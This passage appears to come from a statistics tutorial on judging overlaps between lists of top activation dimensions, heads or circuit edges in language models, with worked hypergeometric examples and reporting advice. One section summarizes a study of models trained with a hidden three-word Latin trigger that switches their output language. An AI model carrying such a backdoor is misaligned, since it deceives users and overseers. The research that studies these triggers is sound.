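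A percentage can make a small overlap look more impressive than it is. If two lists of 36 channels out of 3,600 share two channels, the overlap is 5.6% of each list, more than five times the baseline, but random lists share two or more about 5% of the time.

For the variance, we do have to account for the dependence between dimensions. If one dimension of A is on B, B has one place fewer for the others, so each pair of dimensions has a slightly negative covariance. Including those covariances gives

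$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=K\cdot\frac{n}{d}\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\cdot\frac{d-K}{d-1}.$$

The last factor is the effect of drawing without replacement. It is close to 1 when the lists are short compared with d.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the list sizes as fixed, which they are under a top-K rule. The sizes can vary under a threshold rule, but we can still use the ones it returns, because the symmetry argument makes all sets of a given size equally likely. For example, the rule used by Macocco and colleagues found 28 outlier dimensions in the last layer of mistral-7b and 12 in the last layer of llama-8b. Both models have a hidden size of 4,096, so independent lists of those sizes would share 28 × 12/4,096 ≈ 0.08 dimensions on average.

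Both lists must also come from the same d candidates. For lists pooled over layers, d is the hidden size. In a 32-layer model with a hidden size of 4,096, the expected overlap of two top-20 lists is 0.098. Setting d to the 131,072 combinations of layer and dimension would reduce that figure to 0.003 and make a single match look significant. A researcher who excludes some indices from one list should exclude them from the other too and reduce d by the number excluded.

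The third assumption is that every set of n dimensions is equally likely. It can fail for reasons other than common lineage, and the p-value is then misleading.

Statisticians know the same calculation as the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test. That test starts from a table with four cells, here for two top-20 lists that share two dimensions:

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
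| On list A | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Not on list A | 18 | 4,058 | 4,076 |
| Total | 20 | 4,076 | 4,096 |

Fisher's test holds the row and column totals fixed and computes the probability that the top left cell would be at least 2 by chance. In many experiments the totals could have come out differently, which tends to make the test too conservative. The test suits a comparison of two top-K lists unusually well because choosing K fixes every total.

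### Two top-20 lists from 4,096 dimensions

With d = 4,096 and K = n = 20, the expected overlap is 400/4,096 ≈ 0.098, and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The probability of no overlap is a product of 20 fractions, one for each place on list B:

$$P(X=0)=\frac{4076}{4096}\cdot\frac{4075}{4095}\cdots\frac{4057}{4077}\approx 0.9065.$$

Each later probability follows from the one before it:

$$\frac{P(X=x+1)}{P(X=x)}=\frac{(K-x)(n-x)}{(x+1)(d-K-n+x+1)}.$$

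The first three ratios are 400/4,057, 361/8,116 and 324/12,177, so the probabilities fall quickly.

| Overlap x | Exactly x | At least x | At least x, as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9065 | 1 | always |
| 1 | 0.0894 | 0.0935 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 0.00398 | 0.00408 | 1 in 245 |
| 3 | 0.000106 | 0.000108 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 4 | 0.0000019 | 0.0000019 | 1 in 525,000 |

One shared dimension is therefore ordinary for unrelated models. Two are unusual, and three are rare enough that chance is a poor explanation in a single comparison planned in advance.

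### Fourteen shared dimensions out of fifteen

The same method applies to JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, which have d = 1,536 and share 14 of 15 hot dimensions. Two random lists of 15 would share 225/1,536 ≈ 0.15 dimensions on average, and would have a probability of about 0.14 of sharing at least one.

The tiny probability given earlier for their overlap is easy to calculate by hand, because only two outcomes are at least as extreme. Lists that share exactly 14 dimensions leave out one of A's 15 and include one of the 1,521 dimensions outside A, which makes 15 × 1,521 = 22,815 lists. One more list shares all 15. There are about 4.46 × 10³⁵ possible lists in total, so

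$$P(X\ge 14)=\frac{22{,}816}{\binom{1536}{15}}\approx 5.1\times 10^{-32}.$$

The exact size of such a number has no practical meaning, because a programming error, such as loading the same model twice, is far more likely than a coincidence on this scale.

### Calculating the tail in code

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, includes the hypergeometric distribution. The last lines below do the same calculation with whole numbers, without SciPy.

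```python
from math import comb
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

d, K, n, x = 4096, 20, 20, 2

p = hypergeom.sf(x - 1, d, K, n)              # 0.00408

lists = sum(comb(K, i) * comb(d - K, n - i)
            for i in range(x, min(K, n) + 1))
p_exact = lists / comb(d, n)                  # 0.00408
```

The easiest mistake is to write `x` where the code has `x - 1`. SciPy's `sf` function returns the probability of getting strictly more than its first argument, so when the overlap is two, `sf(2, ...)` returns the p-value for an overlap of three, 0.000108, which is 38 times too small. With an overlap of one, the same mistake turns 0.093 into 0.004 and makes an ordinary result look significant. R's `phyper` also excludes its first argument from the upper tail, so the correct call is `phyper(x - 1, K, d - K, n, lower.tail = FALSE)`. It takes the number of dimensions outside A, `d - K`, where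 SciPy takes `d`.

Subtracting the cumulative probability from 1 works for moderate p-values but fails for tiny ones. Ordinary floating-point numbers near 1 are accurate to about 16 decimal places, so a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³² is lost to rounding. Summing the tail probabilities directly avoids this.

### When approximations are good enough

The binomial distribution treats the n places on list B as independent draws, each with a probability of K/d of hitting list A. It therefore allows the same dimension to appear on B twice. The Poisson distribution simplifies further and uses only the mean, λ = nK/d. For two top-20 lists from 4,096 dimensions, both come close:

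| | Hypergeometric | Binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X ≥ 1) | 0.0935 | 0.0933 | 0.0930 |
| P(X ≥ 2) | 0.00408 | 0.00427 | 0.00447 |
| P(X ≥ 3) | 0.000108 | 0.000125 | 0.000144 |

The Poisson version is handy for mental arithmetic. When λ is small, the chance of at least one match is about λ, the chance of at least two is about λ²/2, and the chance of at least three is about λ³/6.

Both approximations get worse as the overlap approaches the length of the list. For 14 shared dimensions out of 15, the Poisson approximation gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻²³, about 400 million times too high. The conclusion would be the same, but the exact calculation takes one line of code, so there is little reason to publish an approximation.

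A normal approximation is much worse. For two top-20 lists, an overlap of two is 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put the probability below one in a billion, but the true probability is 1 in 245. Reporting overlaps as z-scores is therefore a bad idea when the expected count is far below 1.

### Converting counts to the Jaccard index

Many papers report the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, instead of a count. Two lists of length K that share X dimensions contain 2K − X different dimensions between them, so

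$$J=\frac{X}{2K-X}\qquad\text{and}\qquad X=\frac{2KJ}{1+J}.$$

For lists of different lengths, the denominator of the Jaccard index is K + n − X. When both lists have 20 members, overlaps of one, two and three give indices of 0.026, 0.053 and 0.081. Two such lists that share half their members have an index of only 0.33.

For fixed list lengths, a higher count always means a higher Jaccard index, so the p-value is the same whichever we use. But the index is harder to read and easy to confuse with the shared fraction of a list. The 93% overlap between JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B is a shared fraction, and the corresponding Jaccard index is 14/16 = 0.875.

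The expected Jaccard index depends on how much of the candidate set the lists cover. If they contain fractions a and b of all candidates, chance gives approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

The Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.0025 for two top-20 lists from 4,096 dimensions, but 0.14 for two lists that each contain a quarter of the candidate dimensions. Interpreting a Jaccard index therefore requires knowing the list sizes and d, the number of candidate dimensions.

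### More than two lists

Suppose we have m unrelated models of the same hidden size and want to know how many dimensions are on all m lists. A given dimension is on any one list with probability K/d, and on all of them with probability (K/d)^m. Adding this up over d dimensions gives an expected common count of

$$d\left(\frac{K}{d}\right)^m=\frac{K^m}{d^{\,m-1}}.$$

For three top-20 lists drawn at random from 4,096 dimensions, the expected number of dimensions common to all three is 0.00048, so about 1 in 2,100 trios would share one by chance. At least two of the three lists would share a dimension in about one trio in four, so a dimension shared by only two of three models is not unusual.

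Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, needed this baseline for rankings of the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's word vectors. They took a longer route, counting the ways in which m lists can have exactly k members in common. In the notation used here, their formula is

$$N_m(d,K,k)=\binom{d}{k}\left[\binom{d-k}{K-k}^{m}-\sum_{j=1}^{K-k}N_m(d-k,K-k,j)\right].$$

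The factor in front counts the ways to choose the k common members. The expression in brackets counts the ways to fill each list's other K − k places from the remaining candidates, with the sum removing cases in which all the lists share additional members. Dividing by the total number of combinations, $\binom{d}{K}^m$, gives the probability of each k, from which the mean can be calculated. For lists of 100 out of 768, the reported expected overlap is 13.02 for two lists and 1.69 for three. The shortcut agrees, since 100²/768 ≈ 13.02 and 100³/768² ≈ 1.695.

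The shortcut gives only the mean, whereas a p-value requires the whole distribution. It is possible to get that by adding one list at a time. If the first m − 1 lists have y dimensions in common, the next list contains x of those with the ordinary hypergeometric probability, with y in place of K:

$$P(X_m=x)=\sum_{y}P(X_{m-1}=y)\,\frac{\binom{y}{x}\binom{d-y}{K-x}}{\binom{d}{K}}.$$

Antverg and Belinkov ranked the coordinates by how strongly they responded to a grammatical attribute, such as whether a word is singular or plural. In one method, they averaged the vectors for each value of the attribute and ranked the coordinates by how much the averages differed. In layer 7, the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French shared 70, compared with the 13 expected by chance. The hypergeometric probability of an overlap at least that large is about 10⁻⁵⁰. They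 also compared three ranking methods on 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and in every one the three methods agreed on more coordinates than expected by chance.

Antverg and Belinkov call these coordinates neurons, but they are dimensions of a layer's output, so this is the closest published test to a comparison of hot dimensions. However, the lists are based on how much a coordinate changes rather than how large it is, and both come from one model, so their indices correspond automatically.

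### Overlap tests on heads, edges and neurons

Other interpretability researchers have used the hypergeometric test on different parts of a model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between tokens in their own way. Their models had learned a hidden trigger during training, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch to French or German when it appears in an English text. They asked whether the trigger works through the heads that normally determine the output language.

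To find the trigger heads, the team ran the models on texts with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output for the real trigger. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct next token in French or German. They found the language heads in the same way, using contexts in different languages and no trigger. Then they compared the top 10 heads of each ranking.

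The Jaccard indices were between 0.18 and 0.43, which correspond to 3 and 6 shared heads out of 10. For a model with 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), the probability of sharing at least 3 by chance is 0.00008, and the probability of sharing at least 6 is 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With 512 heads, the probability of sharing at least 3 is still only 0.0006. Even the lowest overlap is therefore hard to attribute to a uniform random draw, which supports the team's conclusion that the trigger uses existing language heads.

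Their formula for the probability of a single count has a misprint in the denominator, which should be the number of possible lists, as in the formulas that follow. Their conversion from Jaccard index to count rounds down, which works for exact values but can fail for rounded ones. For example, a published figure of 0.33 converts to 4.96 heads, which rounds down to 4 when the true count is 5. With 1,024 heads, this would make the p-value about 140 times too large. Rounding to the nearest whole number is safer.

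The same test can apply to much larger sets. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used it on circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. A circuit consists of nodes (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and the edges between them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. They tested the overlap of both nodes and edges between circuits for nine tasks, with a significance threshold of p < 0.01.

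The Jaccard indices for edge overlap are often between 0.05 and 0.15, but even an index of 0.05 can be well above chance. Two circuits of 300 edges with that index would share about 29 edges, whereas chance predicts 2.8. Circuits rarely have the same size, so K and n usually differ. Two of the circuits, for variants of a task about comparing numbers, had 300 and 200 edges, so their expected overlap was 300 × 200/32,491 ≈ 1.8 edges.

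Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, repeated the comparison with ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested grammar and word meaning, and the other five tested abilities such as recalling facts and keeping track of objects. The median Jaccard index between edge circuits was 0.11. The team described the overlap as low, although nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance, and both descriptions are fair. Two circuits that each contain 3% of a model's edges, the average size for one of the larger circuits, would have an index of about 0.015 by chance. An index of 0.11 is about seven times that, but most of the edges in the two circuits are still different.

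For nodes, the same index of 0.11 would be slightly below chance. Node circuits in the 2025 study contained around 25% of the model on average, and two random circuits of that size would have an expected index of 0.14.

Hanna and colleagues point out that the significance of an overlap depends on how one models a random circuit. Every circuit in the 2025 study included all of the feed-forward blocks, so the edges were not all equally likely to be chosen. In both studies, they also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, because overlap alone did not show whether two tasks use the same mechanism.

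A more recent example involves neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined three language models that also accept sound. For a label such as "angry", they ranked the neurons by how much more active they were for that label than for others, once with recordings of angry voices and once with written descriptions. They took the top 100 or 200 neurons from each ranking, choosing the number on separate data. The largest p-value for the overlap between the two sets, across all labels and models, was below 10⁻²⁹.

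Such tiny p-values are easy to reach with so many candidates. One of the models is built on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of 18,944 feed-forward neurons each, or about 530,000 in total. Two random lists of 200 would share 0.075 neurons on average, so even a modest overlap is overwhelming evidence against a uniform draw. But the overlap does not show that the shared neurons are related to anger, since some neurons might respond to any recording and any description. So Lin and colleagues also compared matching pairs, such as angry voices and the word "angry", with mismatched ones. The matching pairs shared significantly more neurons in all nine combinations of model and task that had enough labels to test.

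## Reading overlaps of zero, one, two or three

If two models are unrelated, their top-20 lists from 4,096 dimensions share nothing in 91% of cases. Lists from models with a real connection may share only one or two dimensions. With counts this small, a single match can look like strong evidence or like none, depending on how you summarize it. This is less of a problem in comparisons of neurons or edges, which often involve so many shared members that the exact size of the p-value doesn't matter.

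### One match is ten times the expected number

Two random top-20 lists share 0.098 dimensions on average, and about one unrelated pair in eleven shares at least one (p = 0.093). Comparing an overlap of one with the average is misleading, because overlaps are whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is already about ten times the average. With top-5 lists, a single match would be 164 times the average.

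A confidence interval shows how little one match says about the ratio. Suppose that M of the 4,096 dimensions count as hits, and that a random list of 20 contains x of them. If M is 20, hits are as frequent as they are between unrelated lists, and if M is 200, they are ten times as frequent. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, explain how to get an exact interval for M from x. Dividing its ends by 20 gives an interval for the ratio to chance. The simplest kind of interval, which allows an error of 2.5% at each end, gives these results:

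| Shared dimensions | Ratio to chance | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 34 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 to 51 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 to 65 |
| 3 | 31 | 6.6 to 77 |

The interval for one match includes both 1, the value for unrelated lists, and 50. Bartroff and colleagues' method makes the intervals as short as possible on average, but no method can make them narrow with so few matches. Their R package hyperMCI calculates the intervals.

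The factor of ten can properly be read as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same data are under two hypotheses. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) recommends likelihood ratios for small tables. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lists are unrelated, and under the other they share one dimension for some reason while the other 19 places are random. An overlap of exactly one is 4,096/400 = 10.24 times as probable under the second hypothesis, the same as the ratio to chance. A single match should therefore multiply the odds of such a connection by about ten. If one pair of models in 50 had such a connection, finding a match would raise its probability from 2% to about 17%.

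### A 5% test that rejects 0.4% of the time

For two top-20 lists, overlaps of zero, one, two and three give p-values of 1, 0.093, 0.0041 and 0.00011. Larger overlaps give still smaller values, and no values in between are possible. A result below 0.05 therefore requires at least two matches. Unrelated pairs have that many in only 0.41% of cases, about a twelfth of the nominal 5%. Choi and colleagues identify this discreteness as the main reason Fisher's exact test rejects too rarely.

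A popular remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result:

$$p_{\text{mid}}=P(X>x)+\tfrac12 P(X=x).$$

The mid-p value for one shared dimension is 0.0041 + 0.0447 ≈ 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. For two, it is 0.0021. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe mid-p tests as a balance between exact tests that are too conservative and approximate tests that often exceed their stated error rate. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) also favours mid-p tests, on the grounds that an error rate near the stated level is more sensible than one that is always too low.

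For top-20 lists, however, the mid-p value makes the test too lenient. It counts a single match as significant, so 9.3% of unrelated pairs pass a test with a stated error rate of 5%. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, note that the error rate of a mid-p test can be above or below its stated level. According to *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, the mid-p value is always closer to that level than the exact p-value. This is only barely true here, since the mid-p test's 9.3% is 4.3 percentage points too high and the exact test's 0.41% is 4.6 points too low.

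The result is also sensitive to list length. With lists of 21 dimensions instead of 20, the mid-p value for one match is 0.054, so the test again requires two matches and its error rate falls from 9.3% to 0.5%. Because adding one dimension to each list can change the conclusion, the exact p-value is safer to report for a single pair.

Adding a random number can make the test's false positive rate exactly 5%. The test would then reject chance as the explanation for every overlap of two or more, and for an overlap of one with probability 0.51. Habiger and Rudra point out that randomized p-values vary between repeats of the same calculation, and few readers would accept a claim about two models that depends on something close to a coin flip.

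Habiger and Rudra's alternative is to divide tied outcomes more finely, which makes a test less conservative while keeping it valid. Hot dimensions suit this approach because they have ranks. If the lists share exactly one dimension, let m be the worse of its two ranks. Under the null hypothesis, the match is equally likely to be at any of the 20 × 20 combinations of ranks, so we can use

$$p=P(X\ge 2)+P(X=1)\left(\frac{m}{20}\right)^2.$$

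If the shared dimension ranks third on one list and eighth on the other, m is 8 and p is 0.0041 + 0.0894 × 0.16 ≈ 0.018. If it ranks 20th on either list, p is 0.093 as before. At the 5% level, a single match is significant if m is at most 14, and the test's true error rate is 4.8%. The formula also gives more weight to the top of the lists, where rankings are usually most reliable. The researcher has to choose this test before looking at the ranks, because switching to it after finding a highly ranked match would raise the error rate.

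### How the choice of K changes the verdict

Whether a given overlap is significant depends on the length of the lists. The next table gives the p-values for d = 4,096, the smallest overlap that is significant at the 5% level, and the share of unrelated pairs that reach it.

| K | Expected overlap | p for one | p for two | p for three | Needed for p < 0.05 | Unrelated pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
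| 10 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.00024 | 0.0000012 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.0041 | 0.00011 | 2 | 0.41% |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0013 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.022 | 3 | 2.2% |

A single match is significant only when K is 14 or less. Suppose that dimension 900 ranks 9th in one model and 12th in another, and that the two top-50 lists share no other dimension. At K = 10 the lists share nothing and p is 1. At K = 12 they share one dimension and p is 0.035. With the same single match, p rises to 0.093 at K = 20 and 0.46 at K = 50. A researcher who tried several lengths and reported only K = 12 could present an ordinary result as a discovery.

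If someone tries every K from 1 to 50 and reports the smallest p-value, about 9% of unrelated pairs will produce one below 0.05. This is lower than 50 tests might suggest, because the lists for neighboring values of K, such as 20 and 21, are nearly identical and each test is conservative. But it is still more than 20 times the error rate of a test at K = 20 alone.

Geneticists have studied this problem in detail. In *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences*, Eden, Lipson and colleagues (2007) tested whether certain DNA patterns cluster at the top of a ranked list with no natural cut-off. They calculated the hypergeometric p-value at every possible cut-off and kept the smallest. That minimum is not a valid p-value, so they developed an algorithm that calculates how often a random ordering would produce a minimum at least as small. As a check, they ran the whole procedure on five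 randomly ordered data sets, each with more than 100,000 patterns, and no pattern passed their corrected threshold of 0.001.

This method would suit comparing a fixed list of hot dimensions from one model with a full ranking from the other. *Mutual enrichment in ranked lists* (Leibovich and Yakhini, 2014) covers the case where both lists have a movable cut-off. A simple correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of combinations of cut-offs, which is about 16.8 million for two rankings of 4,096 dimensions. This is far too strict because most of the combinations overlap heavily. In one example with 100 items, the smallest p-value was 0.000051. The simple correction would raise it to 0.51, while an earlier bound gave 0.2 and the paper's bound gave 0.026.

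Simulation is easier than any of these formulas. A researcher can shuffle one model's ranking 10,000 times, search the same values of K each time, and count how often the smallest p-value is at least as small as the real one. *Inferring single-cell and spatial microRNA activity from transcriptomics data* defines its p-value similarly, as the share of possible rearrangements that do at least as well. Each shuffle has to include every value of K the researcher tried, so it helps to write those values down beforehand.

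### Eight models make 28 pairs

A survey of eight models with the same hidden size includes 28 pairs. If no two models are related, we should still expect two or three of the pairs to share a dimension. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the error rate of each test. With the probabilities for top-20 lists in place of α, we get

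$$1-(1-0.0935)^{28}\approx 0.94\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.00408)^{28}\approx 0.11.$$

In 94% of such surveys, at least one pair will share a dimension, and in 11%, at least one pair will share two or more.

The formula assumes independent tests, although each model takes part in seven pairs. This barely affects the result. The exact probability that at least two of the eight lists overlap, calculated by drawing the lists one after another, is 93.8%, compared with 93.6% from the formula. Two pairs that share a model are still independent, because once model A's list is fixed, the lists of B and C are separate random draws. Dependence appears only when three pairs form a triangle. If A and B share dimension 7, and B and C share it too, then A and C must share it.

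The standard correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Hemerik shows that it is valid however the tests depend on each other. For 28 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018, so an overlap of two (p = 0.0041) is not significant and an overlap of three (p = 0.00011) is. Šidák's correction, which requires independent tests, gives almost the same threshold. Because overlaps are whole numbers, the p-value drops from 0.0041 to 0.00011 with nothing in between, and unrelated models would produce a false positive in only about 0.3% of surveys rather than 5%.

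A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/28, and so on. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as a finding. If only two pairs share two dimensions and the rest share fewer, neither pair counts, because their p-value of 0.0041 is more than 2 × 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0036. If three pairs share two dimensions, all three count, because 0.0041 is less than 3 × 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0054.

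Some corrections for multiple testing account for discrete p-values. *DiscreteFDR* (Durand, Junge and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with nine Fisher tests, one of which has only five possible p-values. The usual method finds no significant results, while the discrete method finds two. For a given p-value, it averages the probability that each test would produce one at least that small. If all 28 pairs have the same d and K, this average is no smaller than the p-value, so the method doesn't help. It could help in a survey with lists of different lengths, since a pair of top-10 lists, for example, has a probability of only 0.00024 of producing a p-value of 0.0041 or less.

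Testing each of 32 layers separately turns the 28 model pairs into 896 tests, and a Bonferroni correction then raises the p-value for three shared dimensions to 0.097. This correction is probably too strict, since neighbouring layers often have almost the same hot dimensions. A better method is to randomly renumber each model's dimensions, using the same renumbering in all its layers, and record the smallest p-value across all the tests. Repeating this many times shows how small the minimum tends to be for unrelated models. The renumbering preserves the similarity between layers and removes any correspondence between models. Hemerik describes a family of resampling methods based on this idea, called maxT methods.

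The number of pairs also matters when a study reports only the largest overlap in each group. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied how language models choose between German articles. For each grammatical change, such as replacing "der" with "die", they identified the 1,000 most affected weights, and they reported the largest pairwise overlap in each group of related changes. The "der"/"die" group had five variants (ten pairs), while the "das"/"die" group had two (one pair). The largest of ten overlaps will usually be higher than a single overlap, even if the groups are otherwise alike.

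Their main comparison holds despite this problem. The control group had six pairs and an average maximum of 38.9% across six models, while the groups with a single pair averaged 75% to 80%. The extra pairs gave the control group more chances of a high maximum, yet it still had much less overlap. With hot dimensions, the number of pairs could decide the result. Among three unrelated models, the largest overlap is at least one dimension in about a quarter of cases, compared with 94% of cases among eight.

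To test whether the models overlap more than chance as a group, adding up the overlaps works better than looking for the largest. By chance, the expected total for 28 pairs is 2.7, and the probability of a total of seven or more is about 0.02. If seven of the 28 pairs each shared one dimension, that would be some evidence of a general tendency to overlap, although no single pair would be significant.

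### What a test that needs two matches will miss

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. Suppose two models share one top-20 dimension because of a real connection, such as a copied component, and the other 19 places on each list are random. A test at the 5% level needs two matches, so it detects the connection only if a second dimension matches by chance, which happens about 8% of the time. If the test has to allow for 28 pairs, it needs three matches, and its power falls to 0.3%.

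Two real matches are enough to pass the 5% test if both dimensions reach the top 20 in both models. But if rankings are noisy and each dimension independently has an 80% chance of making each list, both will be on both lists only 41% of the time. Chance matches raise the test's power to about 45%.

More text would make the lists more reliable but could not lower the p-value of a single match, which depends only on d and K. The alternatives are to use ranks, compare more models that may have the same connection, or match dimensions by their activations instead of their indices.

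With power this low, a p-value above 0.05 is very weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Hemerik stresses that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not mean accepting it. When two top-20 lists share one dimension, it is fair to report no significant overlap, but claiming that the models' hot dimensions are unrelated goes well beyond the data.

### Finding no overlap

None of the 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B is one of the model's two dimensions with massive activations. Sun and colleagues took this as evidence that outlier features and massive activations are different phenomena.

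The lack of overlap refutes the claim that the two dimensions with massive activations are simply the most extreme outlier features. If they were, both would have been on the longer list, and neither was, so the conclusion doesn't need a p-value.

An overlap of zero does not show that the two kinds of dimension coincide less often than chance. Random lists of 10 and two dimensions, drawn from 4,096, share 0.005 dimensions on average and have none in common 99.5% of the time. For LLaMA2-13B, with lists of 25 and two from 5,120 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.01. The zero overlaps in both comparisons are therefore what we would expect if the two kinds of dimension were independent. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the two kinds coincide in dimension 1423.

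Zero overlap is evidence that two lists avoid each other only if the overlap expected by chance is about three. With 4,096 dimensions, two lists of equal length would each need at least 110 members for zero overlap to be significant at 5%. If one list has only two members, the other would have to contain about 78% of all dimensions. Studies of hot dimensions seldom use lists that long, so they can rarely detect avoidance.

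### Comparing one overlap with another

Suppose model A shares three of its top 20 dimensions with model B and one with model C. The p-values are 0.00011 and 0.093, so only the first overlap is significant. Concluding that A is closer to B than to C would require a test of the difference between the two overlaps.

A rough comparison puts both results in one table, with 3 matches and 17 misses for B, and 1 match and 19 misses for C. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.60. Chance could easily produce a difference of two matches if both pairs had the same tendency to overlap. B would need seven matches against C's one to reach significance, or five if C had none.

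The p-value depends on the test. For a table with 1 success in 10 under one treatment and 5 in 10 under another, Choi and colleagues list six p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. Some of the spread comes from how the tests treat the total number of successes. The list lengths fix every total when we test a single overlap, but they don't fix the total number of matches when we compare two overlaps. Fisher's test treats that total as fixed, so it is too conservative here. A chi-squared test without a continuity correction gives 0.29 for three matches against one, still far from significant.

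Both overlaps also involve the same 20 dimensions of model A, so a test for matched pairs, such as McNemar's, fits better. McNemar's test uses only the dimensions that match in one comparison but not the other. If the four matches are all different dimensions, the exact two-sided p-value is the probability that four fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1, which is 0.63. The mid-p version, which Fagerland and colleagues recommend over the exact one, gives 0.38. None of these tests provides evidence that A is closer to B.

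### A significant overlap can be small

Long lists have the opposite problem, because even an overlap slightly above chance becomes statistically significant. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) modified a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model so it can process the same token several times before producing the next one. To see how the extra passes changed the model's internal state, Aviss compared the 1,024 largest of 5,376 dimensions after one pass and after four, for each layer and token.

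Each list covers 19% of the dimensions, so two random lists would on average share 19% of their members, or about 195 dimensions. The standard deviation is 11 dimensions, so an overlap of 21% would already be significant at the 5% level. The lowest overlap Aviss reports is 30%, or about 307 dimensions. Its p-value is around 10⁻²¹, even though 70% of the first list's members are missing from the second.

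A simple rescaling makes the size of an overlap clearer:

$$\frac{\text{observed share}-\text{chance share}}{1-\text{chance share}}.$$

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical lists. A raw overlap of 30% becomes 0.14. At the first generated token, the average raw overlap between one pass and two passes was 63.5%, which becomes 0.55.

The lists come from two states of the same model at the same token, so we expect them to be related, and chance is not the most useful comparison. Aviss found that about 86% of the 122,760 comparisons belonged to a stable group with an average overlap of 99%. An overlap of 30% is extremely high for unrelated lists, but it is a drastic change compared with that group.

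Aviss chose K = 1,024 because it separated the stable and unstable tokens most widely, and reports that other values also separated them. Choosing K this way is reasonable for describing a pattern, but in a test of whether two models overlap, it would bias the p-value, because K would be chosen using the same data as the test.

### What to report

A reader can check an overlap claim if the researcher gives the following:

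- the hidden size d, or the number of candidate dimensions if the lists excluded some
- the length of each list and the rule that produced it
- the overlap count, with the index and both ranks of every shared dimension
- the exact p-value, with any mid-p value labelled as such
- an interval for the ratio to chance
- the number of pairs, layers and values of K tested, including those that showed nothing
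- the results for several values of K, fixed in advance

Reporting the shared indices shows whether several overlaps in a survey come from one recurring dimension or from different ones. Publishing the full rankings would also let others try different values of K.

Here is how this might look for one invented pair out of 28, with d = 4,096 and four values of K chosen beforehand:

| K | Shared dimensions (ranks) | p |
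|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 1 |
| 20 | 812 (4th and 17th) | 0.093 |
| 30 | 812, 3051 (22nd and 28th) | 0.020 |
| 50 | 812, 3051 | 0.12 |

The smallest p-value is 0.020. Multiplying it by four to allow for the choice of K gives 0.08, and we would expect about two such results by chance among 28 pairs. If we had only the row for K = 30, this pair's overlap would look significant.

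## When a uniform random draw is the wrong baseline

A hypergeometric p-value assumes that a list is equally likely to be any set of K dimensions. The symmetry argument justifies this assumption for two models that started from independent random weights, but the assumption is false within a single model, because the same few dimensions are hot for almost any input. Two lists from one model will overlap far more than uniform random draws would, even if they come from different prompts, layers or tasks, so a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ may show only that the model has hot dimensions.

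### Fifteen places that never change

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and 15 of them make the top 20 for every prompt. Only the other five places vary, and a random draw from the remaining 4,081 dimensions fills them. The expected overlap between the lists for two prompts is then

$$15+\frac{5\times5}{4081}\approx 15.006,$$

compared with 0.098 for a uniform draw. The p-values change just as drastically.

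| Shared dimensions | p if all 4,096 are equally likely | p if 15 places are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 |
| 16 | 8 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0061 |
| 17 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.000012 |

These two lists must share at least fifteen dimensions, so an overlap of fifteen is not evidence about the prompts, though a sixteenth match might be. The researcher has to identify the fixed dimensions from other texts, because removing every dimension the two lists share would leave no overlap to test.

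Usually the division is less clean, and some dimensions are just more likely to make a list than others. Let $q_j$ be the probability that dimension j makes the top K for a randomly chosen prompt. For two independent prompts,

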